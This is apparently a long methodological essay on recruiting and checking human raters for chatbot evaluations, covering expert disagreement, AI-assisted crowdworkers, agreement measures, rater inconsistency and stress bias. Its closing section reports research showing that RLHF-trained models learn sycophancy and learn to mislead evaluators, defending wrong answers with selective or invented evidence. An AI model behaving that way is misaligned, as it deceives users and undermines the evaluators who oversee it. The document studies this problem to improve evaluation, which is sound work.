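Expert ratings are a good standard of soundness only if experts broadly agree about what is sound, and in mental health they often don't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to calibrate their standards, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the likelihood of harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation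 (roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about ADHD. Interviews suggested that they had different standards rather than that they misunderstood the task. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for stating limits, explaining that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of such scores represents a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

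This harms a before-and-after test less than it might seem, because if one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower, the difference between the old and new answers stays the same. But if training taught the model to say "I'm an AI" in every answer, the strict psychiatrist's scores would rise sharply while the colleague's would barely change, so the test's result would depend on which psychiatrist the developer had hired.

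Doctors seem to do better when they check answers against written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, whereas two people who ticked "met" at random, at the physicians' overall rate of 77%, would disagree about 35% of the time. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so swapping one doctor for another should hardly affect an average score.

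The physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where nearly everyone passed the answer, but in 38.5% of cases in the lowest-scoring group. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that doctors agree about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern is built in, however, because their measure of quality comes from the same judgments. They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller scenarios should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

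Agreement also depends on what the experts judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated 60 answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the user and 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement.

Experts may not need to do all the rating. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters then applied the criteria and reached substantial agreement. Non-specialists can agree and all miss the same clinical mistake, so experts should still check a sample.

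### Do ethicists judge moral questions better?

How cautious a chatbot should be with a suicidal user is partly a moral question, and medical training doesn't settle it, so a developer might consider hiring ethicists as raters. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral philosophers have an advantage on moral questions because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to gather the facts and think.

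The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people in varying order. The order shouldn't matter, but it changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the dilemma in question, and pausing to reflect didn't reduce it. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and lay people for five known biases and did find that the ethicists were slightly less affected by some of them.

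None of these experiments involved chatbot answers. They measured only whether irrelevant details sway people's judgment, and someone can resist such details and still hold terrible moral views. The skills Singer described mostly concern argument, which matters little when a rater just clicks on A or B. Ethicists are probably more useful for writing the dilemmas and explaining what is wrong with an answer than as raters whose choices get extra weight.

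### Raters who ask a chatbot

Any pool of raters loses its independence if its members ask a chatbot which answer is better. The test then partly measures an AI's approval, perhaps even that of the model under test. If a share *c* of the ratings come from a chatbot that prefers the new model with probability *q*, and people prefer it with probability *p*, then

observed win rate = (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*

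Suppose people are evenly split between the old and new models, and the chatbot picks the new model 80% of the time. If 8% of ratings come from the chatbot, the new model's win rate rises from 50% to 52.4%, a lead nearly as large as the one Huang and colleagues called "only just statistically significant". If 84% come from the chatbot, the win rate rises to 75%.

Those two percentages come from real platforms. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had used a language model for a summarising task. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had about 50 people, so the 8% is only four people,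 but a larger study supports it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had probably used AI or some other outside help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) gives a much higher figure for Prolific, 45%, but this counts everyone who copied or pasted text and is best treated as an upper limit.

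All these studies looked at written answers, where pasted text leaves a trace. A preference rating is usually a single click, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI use among raters. Some raters may instead click at random, which is even easier than asking a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suspect that the first group used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

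Better-paid raters also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for this reason. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises the investigation, reports that some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors and quotes one worker as saying that people used AI "all the time". Neither article gives a rate of AI use. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

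AI suggestions can also sway raters who make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which those who saw a model's suggested labels shifted strongly towards them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. When the researchers evaluated a model against these labels, its score in some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

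Choosing the platform carefully may be the most effective countermeasure. Xu and Malkin also asked one group on Prolific not to use AI and flagged nobody in it, though the fall from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use to at least an estimated 27.5%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. An unusual open question can help identify AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one person among all the others.

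Software that claims to recognise AI writing is less promising. International Business Times quotes guidelines that forbid OpenAI's reviewers to use such detectors because they are unreliable, and tell them not to reveal what made them suspicious. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's own check, which tracks behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, wrongly flags only 0.6% of honest participants. But the political scientist Sean Westwood complains in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outside researchers can't verify Prolific's claims because they have no access to its checker.

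*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method called peer prediction for ratings without any text. The developer has chatbots rate the same items, then checks whether a worker's ratings match other workers' ratings more closely than the chatbots' ratings would predict. A worker who copies a chatbot shows no such extra agreement. This can catch workers who always copy, but not reliably those who look at the answers first and then decide when to cheat.

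### A procedure for choosing raters

Before anyone reads the answers, the developer should name the population whose judgment matters, such as British adults, people who ask chatbots about their medication, or psychiatrists who treat suicidal patients. To claim both that the public accepts the new answers and that the advice is sound, the developer needs separate results from two groups of raters, because a combined score could hide public approval of bad advice.

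The next step is to set quotas for recruiting raters. For a public sample, age seems to be the most important quota, followed by country if people will use the model around the world. Experts need quotas too. Three psychiatrists from the same clinic may agree because they share an approach, so it's better to recruit from several schools of thought.

Reports should give results by group as well as overall, with the groups chosen in advance. Suppose raters under 35 prefer the retrained model 60% of the time, and older raters prefer it 45% of the time. Its win rate is 55.5% if 70% of the raters are under 35, and 49.5% if 30% are, so the same model appears to have improved with one pool and slightly declined with the other. Reporting by group shows the difference between age groups, and weighting the groups to match the population gives an overall figure that doesn't depend on how many raters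 from each group enrolled.

The rater pool also has to stay the same between the two measurements. The simplest way to ensure this is to show each rater the old and new answers side by side. If the developer scores the snapshots months apart, the second round should use the same platform, screening, pay and quotas, and preferably the same people. Even then, raters' tastes may change as they get used to chatbots. The developer can detect this, as well as the effect of new instructions, by including two unchanged models in both rounds.

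## Measuring how far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Even well-chosen raters disagree about which of two answers is better, perhaps because one rater was careless, the instructions were vague, or the raters want different things from a chatbot. A developer needs to know how often raters disagree with each other, and how often a rater who sees the same pair twice makes a different choice, because both affect what a win rate means.

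### Three measures of agreement

Suppose Ann and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, one from the old model and one from the new.

| | Ben prefers new | Ben prefers old | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann prefers new | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Ann prefers old | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which they made the same choice, here 50 + 20 out of 100, or 70%. Some of this is luck. If Ann picked the new answer 70% of the time and Ben 60% of the time without reading anything, both would pick the new answer in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases and the old one in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. They would therefore agree in 54% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa compares their actual agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

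kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It pools both raters' choices, 130 for the new model and 70 for the old, and asks how often two choices drawn at random from the pool would differ. The answer is 2 × 130 × 70 / (200 × 199), or 45.7%. Ann and Ben actually disagreed on 30% of pairs, so

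alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.30 / 0.457 = 0.34

With two raters and two options, alpha and kappa are nearly the same. But alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater sees only some of the answers. It also works with rating scales, where it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

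Percent agreement is especially misleading when one verdict is rare. Suppose two raters each flag three answers in 100 as harmful, but never the same ones. They agree on 94% of the answers, but would be expected to agree on 94.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore slightly below zero, and their agreement is no evidence that either can recognise harm.

### Agreement depends on the question

The same raters can agree well on one question and poorly on another. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) analysed 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hate speech. For 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, alpha was 0.78 for sentiment but only 0.55 for whether the comment dehumanised its target. Raters answered both questions about the same comments, so careless raters are unlikely to explain the gap. Judging dehumanisation takes more interpretation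 than judging sentiment, which is often obvious from the words. For instance, about 65% of people thought that a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising.

Rater agreement probably also varies between questions about a chatbot's values. Raters may agree about whether an answer is polite but disagree about whether it respects the user's independence, so the developer should report agreement for each question separately.

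Some disagreement on a scale arises because one rater is stricter than another. Sachdeva and Boudol use a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, to separate the rater's strictness from the difficulty of the question. For a yes-or-no question about hate speech, it comes down to

log(probability of yes / probability of no) = *h* − *q* − *s*

Here *h* is how hateful the comment is, *q* is how hard it is to get a yes to the question, and *s* is the rater's severity, meaning how much convincing the rater needs before calling a comment hateful. Questions with more than two options have an extra term for each step up the scale.

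For a comment with *h* = 2 and a question with *q* = 1, a rater with *s* = 0 says yes 73% of the time and a rater with *s* = 1 says yes 50% of the time. On an easier question with *q* = 0, the figures are 88% and 73%. The left-hand side of the formula differs by 1 between the two raters on both questions, because *h* and *q* cancel. This makes it possible to distinguish a severe rater, who says yes less often across all questions, from a difficult question, to which all raters say yes less often. It only works if raters' comments overlap. If Ann and Ben had rated entirely different comments, nobody could tell whether Ann was severe or had just received milder comments.

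A developer needs this correction when different people score the old and new answers. The correction can also include a term for each combination of rater and question, which would detect a rater who is strict about only one quality, such as the psychiatrist who insisted on an AI disclaimer.

Researchers can also use the model to check whether the scale works. A comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree". On a question about calls for genocide, people's use of the five options did not follow the expected order, so the researchers who built the collection merged them into two. High agreement doesn't rule out this problem. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine AI raters agreed fairly well on whether comments called for violence, with an alpha of 0.76, even though they used the scale's options out of order.

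### How disagreement shrinks a real difference

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who compared answers for its helpful and harmless assistant. If both groups pick each answer equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.26.

To see what this does to a before-and-after test, assume that every pair has one right answer, that all raters are equally accurate, and that they make errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *p* is the chance that a rater is right, then

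*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.63

which gives *p* = 0.755. So each rater is right about 75.5% of the time.

Now suppose the new model really is better on 60% of items. A rater chooses it when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

win rate = 0.6 × 0.755 + 0.4 × 0.245 = 0.551

The new model wins only about 55% of comparisons, so disagreement has cut its measured lead roughly in half. In general, disagreement multiplies the lead over 50% by 2*p* − 1, here 0.51, which under these assumptions equals the square root of kappa. The developer would need almost four times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead as reliably.

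Assuming that the crowdworkers were as accurate as Anthropic's researchers may overstate the crowdworkers' accuracy. If the researchers were right 85% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 69% of the time, and the new model's win rate would fall to 53.7%. Wu estimates from the same 63% agreement that 10–15% of the labels are wrong, which seems too low. If raters made errors at that rate, any two would agree on about 75–82% of pairs.

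Independent errors pull the win rate towards 50% but can't push it past 50% on average. A developer can legitimately correct for this only if each pair has one right answer, for example by raising a measured 55% to 60%.

### When raters want different things

Questions of value may have no single right answer, and a pooled win rate can hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose half the raters belong to a group that prefers the new model 65% of the time, and the other half to a group that prefers it 35% of the time. The pooled win rate is 50%, the same as if training had changed nothing or everyone had clicked at random, even though one group thinks the model has clearly improved and the other thinks it has clearly got worse. With 500 comparisons per group, each group's win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 30-point gap between them is very unlikely to be due to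 chance.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that the right response to disagreement depends on its cause. They distinguish three causes, which a majority vote treats alike. Raters who misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's message when they should judge only the model's answer, need better training and quality control. Ambiguous instructions need to be rewritten. For example, a rule against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a model may quote such language to explain it. When raters have different values, the developer has to decide how to take their views into account.

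Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate. Clarifying what it means to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", for instance, requires deciding whose idea of brotherhood counts. They infer each rater's unstated rules from the ratings. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model that predicts when the rater will call the text unsafe. If the fitted rules differ between raters, the developer can see which subjects the raters treat differently.

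Showing the same pair to the same rater twice gives a simpler clue. If all disagreement came from independent random errors around one right answer, raters would repeat their own choices 63% of the time, as often as they agree with other raters. If they instead repeat their choices 85% of the time, much of the disagreement between raters must be stable. They either want different things or interpret the question differently.

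### How often raters contradict themselves

Most collections of ratings contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts for which the same person had given ratings. One was PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot answers on a slider. The other was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

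Both figures are imperfect measures of inconsistency. An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using a much larger set of pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers. They also matched prompts rather than answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which is often what a good rater should do.

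The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a rater could be right to score them differently. Their closer analysis, which is more useful, counts a response as strongly inconsistent if the rater scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, or scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. By this measure, 78 of the 673 responses (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent.

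The same person can rate equivalent prompts very differently depending on their wording. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across the three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of responses differed by more than 30 points.

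### What lies behind the inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. Because the researchers selected the cases for these differences, the sample illustrates kinds of inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is. They sorted the cases into four types, each of which calls for a different response.

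| Type of response | What lies behind the rating | Suggested response | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | Exclude the rating or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
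| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use the rating | 1 |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is an example of a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater noticed. Someone else gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time. In the one example of a genuine preference, a rater gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

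The sorting depended on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side, so some of these scores may also have changed because the answers next to them were different.

Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political questions. The researchers classified three as constructed preferences, one as a genuine but unsettled view and none as a non-attitude. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they hint that raters do have something to say about values, and that what they say may depend on which consideration occurs to them first.

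### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Inconsistency would be a bigger problem if it pushed ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. They also report that removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

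However, this analysis used no repeated items, so "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. By this measure, someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for pupils' personal details looks inconsistent about privacy, although both scores may be sensible. Someone who gives nearly every privacy prompt a score close to 100 looks consistent and also has a high average. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the researchers measured consistency.

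The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, flipped the majority verdict for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts on which people disagree, and a small change in the panel can easily flip a close vote.

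Still, the result is a good reason not to remove raters after seeing the outcome, because a developer who drops "unreliable" raters may also be dropping people with a particular view of harm. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance is also hard, because age, politics, education and personality barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. The ratings weren't mostly random, since most people's scores varied less within a theme than across random sets of prompts, as one would expect if they had at least roughly settled views.

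### Inattention and better noise models

Raters may instead be inconsistent because they are tired or bored. Someone who rates the same greeting both 10 and 100 may just be dragging the slider anywhere to finish the task. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases. They add that it varies with the wording and the kind of content, which inattention alone would not explain. But inattention could also vary with content, since people probably pay less attention to greetings than to political arguments.

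A meaningless rating affects the win rate in much the same way whether the rater was bored or had no opinion, but the cause matters when the developer tries to fix the problem. Better pay or stricter screening might reduce inattention, but neither will give a careful rater an opinion about two nearly identical answers.

Others might accept the inconsistency and argue that a developer could model it statistically, by extending the Bradley-Terry model to give each rater their own reliability and each item its own difficulty. A person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts would then be treated as having a weak preference for A, which is useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that a single noise model doesn't distinguish a rating that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the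 wording stays the same. They also point out that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, whereas standard models assume that errors have no direction.

The argument from leniency is weak if the method used to measure consistency produced part of the effect. The argument about different kinds of rating is stronger, although a more elaborate statistical model could include a separate category for ratings that carry no information. To fit that model, the developer would need to know how the same person responds to repeated and reworded items, so both sides have reason to collect this data.

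### When raters defend a choice they didn't make

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, assuming that a rater who gives a good explanation must have had a real preference. Wu tested this assumption using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were secretly given the other photograph and explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

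Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page displayed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page displayed the answer the person had rejected. Participants failed to detect 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

In one case, a participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The other wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. When the page displayed this wrong answer, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

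The 91% overstates how thoroughly people were fooled. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the displayed answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen, so these people seem to have remembered their choice without noticing or mentioning the swap. About 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. These nine may have assumed the website was faulty or thought it impolite to complain.

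The experiment was also small, with participants from a single platform, and AI models sorted most of the explanations. The page showed only one answer and required a written reason, whereas raters in an ordinary test see both answers and click on one. Most importantly, the swap happened after the person had chosen, and Wu did not show the pair again and ask for a fresh choice. People can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a minute later, so the study doesn't show that 91% of preferences are unstable.

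A rater's fluent explanation is poor evidence that a rating reflects a real preference, and so is their willingness to confirm an earlier choice. Developers can better test whether a preference is stable by showing the rater both answers again, without indicating which one they picked before.

### Errors that raters share

Sometimes most raters make the same mistake, as when three of the four people who labelled the conversation about piracy failed to flag it.

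Working conditions could lead many raters to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If a share *f* of ratings come from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by *d*, the average probability across all ratings rises by *f* × *d*. For example, if *f* is 20% and *d* is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% in favour of the comforting answer. This bias doesn't depend on the number of raters, so recruiting more people under the same conditions would not remove it.

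Agreement checks would not reveal a bias that stress causes in all raters. Suppose each rater chooses a comforting answer over a more informative one half the time. Two raters choosing independently will agree 50% of the time. If stress makes all of them choose the comforting answer 65% of the time, they will agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. The bias has raised agreement, which a developer might take as a sign of better ratings. Repeating items may not help, because a rater who is stressed both times can make the same biased choice.

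Shared conditions can also make a large pool less informative than it looks. When raters work in groups of *n*, and ratings within a group have correlation *r*, the standard correction divides the number of ratings by

1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Dividing 1,000 by 20.9 shows that these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% win rate would be about 7 percentage points, instead of 1.6 if all 1,000 were independent.

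All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no one has yet measured the correlation among people who rate chatbot answers. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. However, a harmlessness test may be similar to that work if raters spend hours provoking a chatbot into saying something harmful.

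A developer can look for the effect by checking whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If ratings shift at one workplace when its workload changes, but not at others, that is further evidence. If preferences stay stable over time after accounting for the prompts' topics, the effect is less likely. Spreading each kind of comparison across different contractors and times of day would also help keep any single set of conditions from dominating the result.

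### Checks to build into the test

The most useful check is to show each rater some of the pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people can't easily remember their first choice. Repeating them in a different session is better still. They estimate that judging an individual rater takes 15–20 repeats. At a repeat rate of 5%, that means 300–400 items per person, more than many crowdworkers will complete. With fewer repeats per person, the developer can still estimate the consistency of the whole pool.

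As a rough guide, suppose every rating comes either from a settled preference or from a coin toss. If raters make the same choice on a share *s* of repeated pairs, they have a settled preference on a share 2*s* − 1 of them. Raters who make the same choice 80% of the time would then have a settled preference on 60% of pairs and be guessing on the other 40%.

Half of the repeats should show the answers in reverse order. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer seems consistent when the order stays the same, but chooses the opposite answer when it changes. Random placement already prevents this habit from favouring one model. Comparing the reversed repeats with the others shows how common the habit is, and so how many ratings are worthless.

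The developer can also test whether the result depends on the wording of the question. When comparing models, it's best to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the question, giving each version to half the raters at random. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" are a fair pair. It would be unfair to ask whether an answer is "accurate" in one version and "accurate and complete" in the other, because the second question adds a requirement. If the new model wins 58% of comparisons under one wording and 51% under the other, the developer should report both results.

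None of these checks will catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", since that rater can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10–20 raters about how they understand the criteria. The interviews are also an easy way to find ambiguous instructions before the main test.

Finally, raters should be able to say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, though they did not test such an option on chatbot ratings. Many raters would probably use it in a test of values, since people in the study by Petrova and colleagues often declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety. "Both are equally good" and "I have no opinion" should be separate options, because only the first is a judgment about the answers.

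Hurried raters may choose "no opinion" to finish sooner. The developer can try to identify them by including a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a good answer next to one that only repeats the user's question. It should decide before the test how many failures to pick the obvious winner disqualify a rater, and then publish the win rate with and without the disqualified raters.

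## When raters reward flattering or persuasive answers

Repeated items and better wording help identify raters who are careless or have no opinion, but not careful raters who prefer the worse answer every time because it is more pleasant to read or more convincing.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has stopped calling since she missed his wedding, and asks whether he is overreacting. One answer assures her that she did nothing wrong, and another suggests that she apologise. A rater sees only the two texts, so they can't know what the brother would say or whether an apology would mend things. If raters choose the reassuring answer slightly more often, training on their choices will make reassurance more common, and the change will look like an improvement in a test with similar raters.

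Factual questions raise the same problem. A rater who doesn't know whether a drug is safe with alcohol has to judge an answer by how confident and well explained it sounds, so a convincing explanation earns approval whether or not it is true.

### Early experiments on misled raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues first looked for signs of flattery in helpfulness ratings that Anthropic had already collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of a win, though truthfulness helped too. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but that is enough to decide a close comparison such as the one in the Collective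 Constitutional AI study.

A direct test of raters used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the error, while the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, choosing the agreeing answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

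The answers that agreed with the user were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows what kind of answer could fool raters, rather than what assistants normally wrote.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can also produce misleading answers. They trained a small model to answer questions about passages several thousand words long and to argue for its answers, using rewards from a second model that imitated human judgments of such arguments. They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to read the model's argument and decide which of two options was correct. Each person could consult the full passage, had three minutes to decide, and earned a bonus for being right. They didn't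 know whether the argument came from the model before or after training.

Training the model raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They approved the trained model's answers 6 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. When both versions of the model were wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the original version's answers and 65.1% of the trained version's. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

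The increase was smaller, from 40.8% to 48.2%, when the reward came from a general model of people's chatbot preferences. In programming, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The experiments used small models, hard questions and tight time limits, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants. But newer work still finds that people reward agreement, and explains how a slight preference for agreement can grow.

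### How training magnifies a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training changes the probability of each answer to a prompt according to its reward *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. Now take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let *p* be the share of the original model's answers that agree with it. Let *m*1 be the average of e^(β*r*) over the agreeing answers, *m*0 the average over the answers that don't agree, and *Z* the average over all answers. Then

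change in *p* = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*1 − *m*0) / *Z*

Agreement with the false belief grows if and only if *m*1 is greater than *m*0, meaning that agreeing answers make up a larger share of the highly rewarded answers than of answers in general. A model that never agrees with the false belief has *p* = 0, so training has no agreement to amplify.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time, and all answers of the same kind get the same reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β. In the table, the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training.

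| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if raters choose it 55% of the time | Agreement if raters choose it 45% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

A ten-point difference in the raters' choices decides whether the trained model endorses the false belief in most of its answers or hardly ever.

A before-and-after test would barely detect this. If the old model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and the new one 65%, raters with the same 55% preference would give the new model a win rate of about 52%. That would look like a slight improvement, even though the new model endorses the false belief more than three times as often.

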